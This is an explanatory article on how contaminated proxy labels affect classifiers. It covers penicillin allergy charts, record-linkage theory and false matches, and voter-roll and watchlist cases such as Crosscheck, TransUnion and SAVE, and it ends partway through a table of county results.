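# How contaminated proxy labels change what a classifier learns to target

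## What is a proxy label, and when is it contaminated?

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes using recorded facts about them. A bank's classifier, for example, sorts loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters. To build most classifiers, people collect past cases, label each one positive (it belongs to the class) or negative (it does not), and run a program that finds patterns separating the two groups. Often nobody has observed the thing the builders care about, so they use a stand-in called a proxy label, such as an arrest in place of a crime or a medical bill in place of an illness. A proxy label is contaminated if some of the cases marked positive do not belong to the class the builders had in mind. The program then learns from those cases too.

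### From examples to flags

A case's features are the facts recorded about it, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or an applicant's income and credit history. A learning program takes in many training examples, each a set of features with a label, and produces a function that turns a new case's features into a numerical score. A cut-off turns the score into a decision, so that only cases scoring above it are flagged.

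A score need not come from data at all. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the body mass index as an example: weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. Add a cut-off of 30 and the index becomes a crude classifier for diabetes risk. A learned score replaces the fixed formula with frequencies. With unlimited data, the score of someone 176 cm tall who weighs 68 kg would be the share of people of that height and weight who have diabetes. In symbols,

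r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

where X stands for the features, Y for the label, and Y = 1 for a positive. No real data set contains every combination of features, so learning programs approximate this table of frequencies. Where to put the cut-off depends on what mistakes cost. If a wrong flag and a missed case are equally bad, the best cut-off for this score is one half, and if wrong flags do more harm it should be higher.

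Y in this formula is whatever is in the label column of the training file. Suppose the column holds doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. The score then estimates how often people with given features have received a diagnosis, and a diabetic who never saw a doctor counts as healthy. More data and a better program will bring the estimate closer to the true frequency of diagnosis, but not to the frequency of the disease unless the two are the same.

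### Concept, rule and record

In the diabetes example, the target concept is the disease, the class the builders intend the classifier to find. The labeling rule determines which training examples count as positive, here "a doctor entered the diagnosis". The recorded label is the rule's output, a 1 or a 0 in the patient's row.

Social scientists, who have spent decades trying to measure concepts like democracy and ideology, make similar distinctions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt one of their schemes to the evaluation of generative AI. It has four levels: a background concept, meaning everything people understand by a word; an explicit definition; the measurement instruments, such as guidelines for annotators; and the measurements themselves. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers must choose the groups and tie "demeaning" to something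 observable, such as a sentence that equates a group with an animal, before they can tell annotators what to count. The labeling rule is one of the instruments, and the recorded label is a measurement. Wallach and colleagues separate the levels because people argue about them in different ways. The people affected may have as much to contribute as the engineers on whether a definition captures the right idea, while checking that a procedure applies the definition correctly is a more technical matter.

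In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the unobserved target and Y for the recorded proxy. Their pairs of target and proxy include medical need and cost of care, recidivism and re-arrest, creditworthiness and loan default, and job performance and a supervisor's reviews. They use the term "measurement model" for an assumption about how Y* and Y are related, which developers often make without stating it.

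Ordinary testing cannot check this assumption. Developers usually test a classifier on cases they kept out of the training data, but those cases carry the same proxy, so a good result shows only that the classifier predicts the proxy. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work by Chouldechova and others, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and lists the worries that remain. A perfect forecast of re-arrest, for instance, would still miss every offender whom the police never caught. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook that contains *Classification*, states that biases in the definition of the target are "guaranteed to bias the predictions" relative to what the builders meant to predict, whereas errors in other attributes need not.

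Writers disagree about how broadly to define "proxy." *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) favors limiting the term to labels that are a different kind of property from the target, as when the cost of care stands in for the severity of an illness. The paper notes that under the broad definition, all supervised learning uses proxies, since no recorded variable is ever identical to the thing of interest. The narrow definition is useful for choosing between two possible labels. The broad one works better for studying wrong positives, because a correct diagnosis on the wrong patient's chart is the right kind of property but still misleads.

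### How wrong positives get in

Contamination is the share of examples labeled positive that do not belong to the target concept. It can be very high in records that professionals use every day. About 10% of US patients report a penicillin allergy, according to *Clinical Features of Penicillin Allergy*, a guide for clinicians from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Doctors who see the allergy on a chart tend to prescribe other antibiotics, which are often broader-spectrum and sometimes less effective. Yet most patients with this entry can take penicillin. In *De-Labeling of Penicillin Allergy in the Emergency Department*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis of more than 5,000 people with a reported allergy who took a test dose. At least 94% had no significant reaction. If the target concept is "people who would react to penicillin today", contamination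 in that group was at least 94%. The figure for all patients with the entry may be lower, since clinicians have reason to withhold a test dose from anyone with a history of severe reactions. Chen and colleagues also quote a wider range, 80% to 95%.

A person can be wrongly labeled positive because they were mistaken for someone else. Patients have records in many separate systems, and staff or software must match them, often without a shared identification number. *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy* (2018) reports that a single Houston health system held 2,488 records under the name Maria Garcia, 231 of them with the same birth date. Some are probably duplicates of one woman's record, and some probably belong to different women. If a clerk merges two different women's records, one woman's allergy can appear in the other's record. This error is called a false match. Linkage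 programs try to avoid it by giving each pair of records a match weight, a number that is higher when their agreement is less likely to be due to chance. Staff can also overwrite one patient's record with another's data, which *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* lists as a risk to patient safety. Background checks on prospective tenants have the same problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Statement regarding the advisory opinion to curb false identity matching* criticized companies that match people to records by name alone, because many people may share a first and last name.

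A label can also be attached to the right person but out of date. Roughly 80% of people with a true immediate penicillin allergy, the kind triggered by IgE antibodies, lose their sensitivity after ten years, but the entry stays on their chart until someone removes it. Chen and colleagues reviewed 144 patients with a penicillin allergy entry who came to the emergency department of a veterans' hospital in Los Angeles, and 130 of them had last reacted more than ten years earlier. Those entries may have been correct when doctors made them.

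Finally, the definition may be broad enough to include people nobody meant to include. Nausea after a pill is a side effect, not an allergy, but clinicians do record stomach upsets, headaches and fatigue as allergies. Nine of the 144 patients in Los Angeles had a gastrointestinal reaction recorded. The patient is the right one and the event happened as described, but in practice "allergy" has come to mean any bad experience with the drug.

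Many class definitions have a boundary that somebody simply chose. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives an example from consumer credit, where lenders commonly count a customer as defaulting at three months in arrears but could just as reasonably choose four. A customer three and a half months behind is a defaulter only under the first rule. Where the class is a military target, a looser boundary can get people killed. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* relays insiders' accounts that the Israeli military loosened its criteria for a "Hamas operative", so that police and civil defense workers counted as members.

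Proving that a label is wrong does not explain how the error arose. A man who takes a test dose without harm may have outgrown a real allergy, had a viral rash that a doctor blamed on the drug, or been confused with an allergic patient of the same name. *Pharmacist-led penicillin allergy interventions and delabeling outcomes*, a 2026 review, cites both fading sensitivity and misclassified reactions as reasons the entries are so often wrong. At the Los Angeles hospital, pharmacists removed the entry for 41 patients after an assessment alone and for 19 more after a test dose, and an allergy clinic cleared another 11. The total, 71 of 144 patients, or 49%, probably understates the contamination, because 34 of the 58 patients whom the hospital referred to the clinic did not attend. The cause of an error matters much more for training a classifier on the charts than for correcting them, because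 patients whose labels are wrong for the same reason may also share other traits.

### Base rate, precision and false positive rate

Four quantities describe how well a flag matches the target concept. The base rate, b, is the share of the whole population that belongs to the concept. The true positive rate, t, is the share of people in the concept who are flagged. The false positive rate, f, is the share of people outside the concept who are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the concept.

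The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, because both concern wrong flags, but they divide by different groups. A false positive rate of 5% means that 5% of outsiders get a flag. It does not mean that 5% of flags are wrong. To get from one to the other, count the flags. Members with a flag make up t × b of the population, and outsiders with a flag make up f × (1 − b). Precision is the first group divided by both together:

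precision = (t × b) / (t × b + f × (1 − b)).

This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for reversing a conditional probability, applied to flags.

Suppose a town has 10,000 people, 100 of whom belong to the class, a base rate of 1%. A classifier that flags 90% of members and 5% of everyone else would flag 90 members and 495 of the 9,900 outsiders, so its precision would be 90/585, or about 15%. If 1,000 of the townspeople belonged to the class, the same classifier would flag 900 members and 450 outsiders, and its precision would be 67%. Diagnostic tests show the same pattern. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, the rarer a disease is, the less likely a person who tests positive is to have it, even though the test's error rates stay about the same.

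The same arithmetic applies to labels, because a labeling rule also picks people out of a population. Its precision is one minus the contamination. If a labeling rule had produced the town's 585 flags, 85% of the positive examples given to a learning program would be outsiders, even though the rule was wrong about only one outsider in twenty. A developer's reported precision can therefore be misleading, because a classifier can have high precision against the recorded labels and low precision against the target concept, and the developer can usually calculate only the first.

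### Blur or replacement

What a classifier learns from a contaminated label depends on whether the errors are related to the features, not only on how many there are. Hand worked out a simple case in which the same small share of each class is mislabelled, regardless of people's features. The errors pull the estimated odds toward even but leave everyone in the same order, so the classifier still targets the intended class, though less sharply. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) notes that when the difference between the proxy and the true label is not random, a model may predict the proxy well and still be inaccurate about the true label. Its example is re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. If the police arrest people more readily in one district than in another for the same conduct, an address helps to predict re-arrest without revealing anything about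 conduct.

Errors in the penicillin charts could affect a classifier trained to find people with the allergy in two ways. A few chart mix-ups, scattered among patients who have nothing else in common, would mostly dilute the real pattern without adding another. But the thousands of patients whose upset stomachs were recorded as allergies may well have similar illnesses and medicines. A classifier that learns those similarities will get better at finding people with sensitive stomachs, while scoring well on every test against the charts. The mix-ups are random contamination, and the upset stomachs are feature-dependent contamination, in which the wrong positives share features that a classifier can learn. This distinction leads to the main question of when wrong positives only blur the class that a classifier learns and when they replace it with a different one.

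## How does record linkage decide that two records are one person, and how does it err?

Mistaken identity has the most developed theory of all the ways wrong positives get into training data. Suppose a hospital wants to train a classifier on its patients' charts, but the diagnoses it needs as labels are in an insurer's file. Record linkage is the task of deciding which records in the two files belong to the same person. Every false match gives one person's label to another person's features.

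Most linkage programs still use a model from Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). They formalized a method that Howard Newcombe and colleagues had used in the 1950s to link vital records, such as birth and marriage records.

### From fields to a match weight

The model works on pairs of records, one from each file. A pair is a match if both records describe the same person and a non-match otherwise. A program compares the two records field by field and bases its decision only on the agreement pattern, for example "surname and first name agree, birth date differs".

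Two probabilities determine how much a field counts. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when the pair is a match. It is below 1 because clerks mistype and people change their names. The u-probability is the chance that the field agrees when the pair is a non-match. For surnames, this is roughly the chance that two random people share one. An agreement is m/u times as likely for a match as for a non-match, and a disagreement is (1 − m)/(1 − u) times as likely.

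Fellegi and Sunter assume that fields agree independently of each other, both among matches and among non-matches. The ratios for the separate fields then multiply, and their logarithms add up to the match weight:

w = sum of log₂(m/u) over the fields that agree + sum of log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) over the fields that differ.

With base-2 logarithms, each extra point of weight doubles how likely the pattern is for a match relative to a non-match.

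Take a file of 1,000,000 people and a file of 10,000, with three fields in common.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| First name | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.6 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/25,000 | +14.6 | −5.1 |

A pair that agrees on all three has a weight of 32.0, which means such agreement is about 4.4 billion times as likely for a match as for a non-match.

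Using a single u for all surnames is a simplification. Fellegi and Sunter give formulas that assign more weight to agreement on a rare name than on a common one. *Matching and Record Linkage* (Winkler, 1993) gives the example of an American file, where agreement on "Vijayan" counts for more than agreement on "Smith". Winkler adds that the name frequencies should fit the place, since Hispanic surnames are common in Los Angeles and French ones in Montreal. Programs also give partial credit when names nearly match. Winkler describes a scale from 0 to 1 on which "dixon" and "dickson" score 0.853.

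Nobody knows in advance which pairs are matches, so m and u have to be estimated. One approach combines published name frequencies with known rates of typing errors. Another solves for m and u using counts of the agreement patterns between the two files. With three fields, these counts give seven equations for seven unknowns (three m's, three u's and the number of matches). Later programs use the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating how likely each pair is to be a match and recalculating m and u from those estimates. EM sorts the pairs into two clusters, but these may not correspond to matches and non-matches. Winkler reports that with names and addresses it tends to separate pairs who live at the same address from pairs who do not, which groups a husband and wife with the true matches.

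### Two thresholds and the clerks between them

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds on the match weight. Pairs above the upper threshold become links, and pairs below the lower one become non-links. Pairs in between are possible links and go to clerical review, where a person compares the records and may look for more information.

This work takes a lot of time. For the US Census of Agriculture, the Census Bureau had to find duplicates among six million records from 12 sources. In 1987 it used improvised matching rules, which left 28.9% of the records for clerks to review. The clerks spent 14,000 hours on them. In 1992 software built on the Fellegi–Sunter model left 19.7%, and the clerks needed 6,500 hours. The share of records that the computer and clerks together identified as duplicates rose from 14.1% to 20.9%.

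Fellegi and Sunter's rule, a form of likelihood-ratio test, requires the user to choose two error levels: μ, the largest acceptable probability of linking a non-match, and λ, the largest acceptable probability of rejecting a match. The rule sorts all agreement patterns by match weight. It links patterns from the highest weight down until their combined probability among non-matches reaches μ, and rejects patterns from the lowest weight up until their combined probability among matches reaches λ. Clerks review the rest. Their main theorem states that no other rule using the same comparisons and error levels leaves a smaller proportion of pairs undecided, because the patterns with the highest weights use up the least of μ for each true match they link.

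This guarantee is narrower than the word "optimal" suggests. By a corollary in the same paper, any two thresholds give the best rule for some pair of error levels, so even a linker who sets them carelessly has an optimal rule. The guarantee also requires accurate values of m and u, and it applies only to the fields the linker chose to compare. Most important, the number of people who are actually in both files does not appear in the theorem, as Fellegi and Sunter point out. One of their error levels is conditional on the pair being a non-match, and the other on its being a match. They note that this would change if the aim were to minimize the total number of mistakes or their cost.

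The thresholds also cannot recover a match if its two records are never compared. The two files in the example make 10 billion pairs, and comparing them all in detail may be impractical. Linkers therefore use blocking, comparing only records that already agree on something, such as a postal code. In Winkler's example of two lists of 300,000 businesses, blocking on ZIP code cuts 90 billion pairs to 30 million. But blocking can miss matches. In a test on lists of petroleum sellers, with 3,050 known matches that had somewhat similar names and addresses, the best single blocking rule missed 45.5% of them. Using three rules, and comparing any pair that satisfied at least one, reduced the loss to 3.7%. Ritchie and Smith (2018), in *Confidentiality and linked data*, observe that blocking on surname can miss people who took a spouse's name between the dates of the two files.

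### The same weight at different overlaps

A pair of records that agrees on all three fields is more likely to be one person when the two files have more people in common. Among non-matches, the chance of agreeing on all three fields is 0.001 × 0.005 × 1/25,000, or 2 in 10 billion. The files contain almost exactly 10 billion non-matches, so about 2 pairs of different people will agree on all three fields by coincidence. Among matches, the chance is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97, or 87.5%.

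A full agreement has a match weight of 32.0 in all three of the following cases, but the chance that it is correct depends on how many people are in both files. If 100 people are in both, the expected counts are 87.5 true full agreements and 2 false ones, so about 98% of full agreements are correct. If only one person is in both, the expected counts are 0.875 true and 2 false, so about 30% are correct. If all 10,000 people in the small file are also in the large one, about one full agreement in 4,000 is wrong.

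Sadinle, Hall and Fienberg, in *Approaches to Multiple Record Linkage* (2011), write the general formula, which is Bayes' rule with pairs in place of people. In terms of odds,

odds that a pair is a match = 2^w × (number of matches / number of non-matches).

With 100 shared people, the last factor is 100 in 10 billion, and multiplying it by 4.4 billion gives odds of about 44 to 1. With one shared person, the odds are 0.44 to 1. The match weight supplies only the 4.4 billion, and comparing two records doesn't reveal how many people the files share. A linker may have a fair idea of that number when joining a hospital's patients to their insurer's file, but very little idea when searching two states' voter rolls for people who voted twice.

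Weaker patterns suffer much more. These are the expected counts when 100 people are in both files.

| Agreement pattern | Match weight | Matches | Non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields agree | 32.0 | 87.5 | 2 |
| Surname and birth date agree, first name differs | 20.1 | 4.6 | 398 |
| First name and birth date agree, surname differs | 17.8 | 4.6 | 1,998 |
| Both names agree, birth date differs | 12.4 | 2.7 | 50,000 |

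A weight of 20.1 means the pattern is more than a million times as likely for a match as for a non-match, yet only about one pair in 90 with that pattern is a match. If the linker sent the two middle patterns to clerical review, the clerks would read about 2,400 pairs to find nine matches. They could recognize those nine only with information from outside the three fields.

### Two quantities called the false match rate

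Linkage specialists use "false match rate" for two quantities. One is the share of non-matching pairs that the program links, which is Fellegi and Sunter's μ and corresponds to a classifier's false positive rate. The other is the share of links that are wrong, which corresponds to one minus precision. Both are calculated over pairs of records instead of people. If the links supply a classifier's labels, the second rate is the one that matters for contamination.

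The false match rate can be very low even when most links are wrong, because non-matches far outnumber matches. Suppose the linker in the example accepts every pair with a weight above 17, which covers the first three rows of the table. It then links 2,398 of the 10 billion non-matches, a false match rate of about one in four million. It also links 97 of the 100 matches, so 96% of its 2,495 links are wrong.

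Lahiri and Law (2015), in *Analysis of Statistical Models with Linked Data*, show the same confusion on a smaller scale. They took 3,711 pairs, of which 441 were true matches, and set μ, the limit on the share of non-matches that are linked, at 5%. With weights from the EM algorithm, the program linked 488 pairs, 62 of them wrongly. Those 62 were 1.9% of the non-matches, well within the limit, but 12.7% of the links. With weights carried over from historical data, 731 of 1,172 links were wrong, or 62%. The definition of μ was only part of the problem in that case, because the program had also exceeded the limit by linking 22% of the non-matches. The old values of m and u evidently did not suit the new files.

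Linkage can be very accurate in favorable conditions. Winkler's *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* (2011) reports that, according to extensive field checks, 0.2% of the computer's matches for the 1990 US census were false. The Census Bureau was matching the census to a follow-up survey to estimate how many people it had missed, and most people in such a survey should also be in the census. The bureau also estimated m and u separately for 457 regions and employed 200 people to review the unclear pairs. When the number of unclear pairs jumped in three regions in one week, the staff traced the problem to two keypunchers who had bypassed the checks on year of birth. According to Winkler, very few projects estimate their error rates, so a quoted false match rate may be just the μ that someone entered rather than a measured rate.

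### When fields do not agree independently

The calculation of 2 chance agreements multiplied three u-probabilities. Multiplying them is correct only if, among pairs of different people, those who share a surname are no more likely than others to share a first name or a birth date. In real populations, they are often more likely to do so. Resnick (2017) explains that names vary by ethnicity, so two strangers who share a first name are more likely than average to share a surname.

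To see how much this can matter, suppose instead that everyone in the example's 10,000-person file belongs to one ethnic community, which makes up a tenth of the large file and shares no names with anyone else. Within the community, 1 in 100 pairs of people share a surname and 1 in 20 share a first name. In nine-tenths of all comparisons, the person from the large file is outside the community, so neither name agrees. Over all pairs, surnames therefore agree 1 time in 1,000 and first names 1 time in 200. These are the same u-probabilities as in the original example, so a full agreement still has a weight of 32.0.

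But both names now agree in 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/20 of the pairs, or one in 20,000, instead of the one in 200,000 expected under independence. This raises the expected number of coincidental full agreements from 2 to 20. With 100 people in both files, a full agreement is a correct match 81% of the time, not 98%. With only one person in both files, it is correct 4% of the time. The people the program wrongly picks from the large file all belong to the community, so they are not a random sample of that file.

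Age creates a similar dependence. Ritchie and Smith note that names go in and out of fashion, so two women called Mildred are more likely to be close in age than two women picked at random. Families cause the most trouble, since twins share a surname, a birth date and often an address, while a father and son may share a full name and an address. Winkler reported in a 1993 chapter that, in census-type files, dependence between fields was moderate among matches but dramatic among non-matches, because of pairs such as husbands and wives or siblings at one address. A common remedy is to allow each record only one match, so that a husband's record, once linked to his own record in the other file, can't also be linked to his wife's. This helps less when the correct match is missing from the other file.

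Specialists disagree about how much the independence assumption matters. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage was "quite robust against departures from independence" as long as the files held enough identifying information, though they conceded that the weights would lose their meaning as probabilities. Lahiri and Law cite later studies by Winkler that found good decision rules in some data despite substantial dependence, but warn that the estimated false match rate is then unreliable. These positions are compatible because dependence can leave pairs in nearly the right order, from best to worst, while making the predicted number of errors badly wrong. This may not matter to a linker who only wants the top-ranked pairs for clerks to check, but it will mislead one who uses the model to estimate how many links are false.

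When identifying information is poor, the links can be wrong. *CVPL*, a 2026 paper on privacy, used the Fellegi–Sunter method to test whether someone could re-identify people in data altered to protect them. Such alterations often preserve correlations between fields to keep the data useful. In that test, the method linked 93% of the records, but only 13% of the links were correct.

*FlexRL* (2026), which introduces a linkage package of the same name, compares several programs on Italian household survey data containing 898 true links. The fields included sex and occupation, which were associated with each other, and the package's guidance is to merge such fields or drop one. Under default settings, fastLink, which implements the Fellegi–Sunter model, found 467 of the true links and made 850 false ones. FlexRL found 297 and made 103 false ones, while another program made more than 339,000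 false links. The comparison comes from a single random run, and the programs differ in their default decision rules as well as their models, so the errors cannot all be attributed to dependence between fields. Still, the choice of software and settings can determine whether most of the links are correct.

### What false matches do to later statistics

Statisticians studied how false matches affect regression long before such matches became a concern in work on classifiers. A regression line describes how an outcome y, such as income, changes with a predictor x, such as years of schooling. If x comes from one file and y from another, a false match pairs one person's schooling with another person's income.

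John Neter, Scott Maynes and R. Ramanathan worked out the simplest case in 1965. In the account that Scheuren and Winkler (1993), in *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched*, give of their model, every record has the same chance of a wrong link, and a wrong link is equally likely to lead to any other record. Let h be the share of links that are wrong, and let the true relationship be y = a + bx plus random variation. For correct links, the average outcome at a given x is a + bx. For wrong links, it is just the average outcome in the whole file, ȳ, whatever x is. The linked file therefore has an average outcome of

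(1 − h)(a + bx) + hȳ,

and the slope of this line is (1 − h)b. If a year of schooling truly adds $50 to weekly pay and 20% of the links are wrong, the regression will report $40. Dividing by 1 − h restores the right figure, provided the analyst knows h.

False matches also make a relationship look noisier than it is. Wang, Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this in *Regression with linked datasets subject to linkage error* (2022), using fictitious data modeled on an Italian survey to predict household income in 2010 from income in 2008. The earlier income accounts for 52% of the variation in the later one when the links are correct, but only 3% after a faulty linkage. An analyst who saw only the linked file might conclude that the two incomes were almost unrelated.

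Scheuren and Winkler accepted the general approach but doubted that a wrong link is ever equally likely to lead to anyone in the file. A typing error in a name leads to people with similar names. Lahiri and Larsen (2005), in *Regression Analysis with Linked Data*, therefore let the probabilities differ from pair to pair. Suppose a given income belongs to Ann with probability 0.7 and to Beth with probability 0.3. Their method pairs that income with 0.7 times Ann's schooling plus 0.3 times Beth's, then fits the line in the usual way. The slope is unbiased if the probabilities are right and if, among people with the same schooling, wrong links are unrelated to income. Wang and colleagues consider it an obvious shortcoming that the analyst must know or estimate these probabilities, since someone who receives only the finished file often doesn't know how the linkage was done.

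Clerical review can supply some of the missing information. *Optimal Estimating Equation for Logistic Regression with Linked Data* (Tsui, Dasylva and Chu, 2017) refines a method by Chipperfield and others for yes-or-no outcomes, like the labels of a classifier. Clerks check a random sample of links, and the analyst uses the sample to estimate how likely a link is to be correct given the person's features and recorded outcome. The method allows wrong links to be related to the outcome, but it assumes that the clerks are right and that missing links are random.

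Missed links are often not random. Scheuren and Winkler point out that people with low incomes may be harder to match by name and address. An analyst who raises the match threshold to remove false matches could then lose many of the people who matter most to a study of income.

The simple correction, dividing by 1 − h, assumes one error rate for everybody, so it no longer works if wrong links are more common among some people than others. *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage* (2025) simulated files in which half the people overlapped. The predictor x averaged 0 for people with a true partner in the other file and 1, 3 or 5 for people without one, so false matches involving people without a partner tended to bring in an unusually high x. In the worst case, confidence intervals from ordinary regression on the linked file contained the true slope only 2.8% of the time.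 Methods that accounted for uncertainty about the links achieved 81% to 84%. Dividing by 1 − h would not have repaired the ordinary regression, because the chance that a link was wrong rose with x.

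## Why do lists of rare people fill up with the wrong names?

Government agencies and companies keep lists of small groups of people, such as voters who cast two ballots, gang members or suspected terrorists. Because so few people belong to these groups, a rule that wrongly flags only a small fraction of everyone else can still add more wrong names than right ones. The rule might confuse two people, rely on an outdated fact or define membership too broadly.

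Most of these lists come from a database comparison or a form that an officer filled in, not from a learned classifier. As far as public records show, nobody used any of the lists below as training labels. But a labeling rule produced each one, and someone later checked at least some of the entries on most of them. A developer training a classifier to recognize noncitizen voters or gang members would need known examples. A list like these would be the obvious source, and using it would carry its errors into the training data.

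### Same name, different person

Americans who move to another state often register to vote there without canceling their old registration. The Kansas secretary of state's office ran the Interstate Crosscheck Program, a consortium of states that tried to find these duplicates and anyone who used them to vote twice. Crosscheck sent each state a list of its registrations that shared a first name, last name and birth date with a registration in another member state. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million records and flagged over a million. The following year it announced 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states.

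In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) checked part of this output using the lists that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa, with an added column showing whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers in each pair matched. Two different people have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so a pair of registrations with matching digits almost certainly belongs to one person. The 2012 list had 100,140 pairs, and 34,900 of them had the digits for both registrations.

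| Iowa pairs, 2012 | Same last four digits | Different last four digits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Both registrations used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier registration used | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later registration used, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither used | 14,008 | 3,178 |

How contaminated the list was depends on the target concept. About three-quarters of the entries were correct if the target was people registered in two states, but at most seven of the 34,900 were correct if the target was people who voted twice. Looking only at pairs in which both registrations were used to vote does not help much, because 1,476 of those 1,483 pairs (99.5%) belonged to two different people.

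About three million pairs of votes nationwide in the 2012 presidential election shared a first name, last name and birth date. Goel and colleagues estimated how many such pairs would arise by coincidence and concluded that two different people had cast the votes in 97% of cases. For the Crosscheck states alone, the same method gave 99.4%, very close to the figure from the Social Security digits.

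Even the remaining 3% may not be double voters, because election offices sometimes record a vote against the wrong name. If they never did, the 3% would amount to about one voter in 4,000. Goel and colleagues give the example of Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator who appeared to have voted in two states in 2004. His mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration instead of her own. If clerks wrongly recorded votes for 1.3% of registrations, those errors alone would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. In an audit of Philadelphia's poll books, the researchers found that 1% of the registrations with no vote in the book had one in the electronic file. They caution that Philadelphia may not be typical.

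Cancelling registrations on the list could do more harm than double voting did. Indiana told local registrars to cancel a registration if another state had a later one with the same name and birth date. Among the Iowa pairs with matching Social Security digits, people had used the earlier registration to cast 2,542 apparently legitimate single votes and seven double votes. For every double vote it prevented, Indiana's rule would therefore have cancelled more than 300 registrations that people had used to vote legitimately.

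These people were correctly matched to their own registrations, but someone who moves away and later returns may be voting on the older one. States also disagree about whether the date on file is when a voter first registered or when a clerk last changed the record. Crosscheck's guide was stricter than Indiana's law. It advised canceling the earlier registration only if the last four Social Security digits matched and the middle names were consistent. But in 65% of the Iowa pairs, at least one record lacked those digits, so officials often could not follow that advice.

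Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the Iowa pairs are not a random sample and that double voting may be unusually rare among them. Even if it were ten times as common, the rule would block many more legitimate votes than double votes. Kris Kobach, who ran Crosscheck as Kansas secretary of state, argued that even one case of voter fraud was too many. In 2019 a federal appeals court kept Indiana from enforcing its law, and Kansas agreed to suspend Crosscheck as part of a settlement.

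Unlike Crosscheck, which also compared birth dates, TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sold businesses an alert based on names alone. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control publishes a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. TransUnion's software compared a customer's first and last name with the names on this list and, if they matched, added an alert to the credit report. In 2011 a California car dealer saw one of these alerts and refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez, who had no connection to anyone on the list.

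Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with an alert in their files. TransUnion argued that the alerts were not false, because they described a customer only as a "potential match". In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that being presented to a business as a potential terrorist was still a real injury, so the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses over a seven-month period could sue. The Court ruled five to four that the other 6,332 could not, because no business had seen their alerts.

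A customer with a common Spanish or Arabic name is more likely to match a list with many such names on it than a customer called Thorvaldsen is. A classifier trained on the alerts could easily learn that pattern.

Some large counts of this sort have never been checked. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced that more than 250,000 noncitizens were registered to vote in California, New Jersey, Nevada and Pennsylvania. It did not explain how it had counted them. David Becker, an elections expert, cited a White House official as saying that the department had used commercial data (Jacobson and Sherman, 2026). Becker said such data lack the Social Security and driver's license numbers needed to tell people apart, which would "create a lot of false matches". The department was more cautious in its letters to the states than in its public statements, calling the work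 a preliminary review and saying there "may be as many as" the stated number.

### Right person, outdated record

Immigrants often receive a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration's records may still list them as noncitizens after that. A search of those records can therefore find the right person but report the wrong citizenship status. This is the main weakness of SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), an online service the US government now offers states for checking their voter rolls.

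US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs SAVE, which the government created in 1987 so that benefit offices could check applicants' immigration status. Election offices rarely used it before 2025 because they had to pay for each search, check one person at a time, and supply an immigration number that they seldom had (Friedman and Orey, 2026, *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*). In 2025 USCIS dropped the fee, let states upload thousands of records at once, and allowed searches by Social Security number. By October 2026, election offices in 29 states had signed up.

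According to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), a search begins when an official uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and identifying numbers. SAVE first compares each entry with Social Security records. If it finds the person but cannot confirm citizenship, and if an immigration number is available, it searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst reviews any case that is still unresolved. If the analyst cannot resolve it, SAVE tells the state to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

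The list therefore consists of people whose citizenship the search did not confirm, a larger group than noncitizens. Records of naturalization, the process by which immigrants become citizens, are among the most accurate evidence, and DHS holds them. But according to The Texas Tribune, which investigated SAVE with the news organization ProPublica, USCIS told Missouri that it could not search some of its best records without an immigration number, which it could not always find. In record linkage, failing to connect two records of the same person is called a missed match. Crosscheck listed the wrong people because of false matches instead. The usual remedy for false matches, requiring stronger evidence before linking records, would make missed matches more common.

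Results from states and counties show how much the lists shrank once officials looked at other records.

| Place | Names on the list after SAVE | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, review announced January 2026 | 8,836 | Staff could not immediately verify 486 as citizens; the state confirmed one noncitizen |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 left after a revision in January 2026 |
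| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 33 left after the same revision |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 proved citizenship; 14 had declared themselves noncitizens |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 were citizens |
| Duval County, Texas | 3 | All 3 were citizens |

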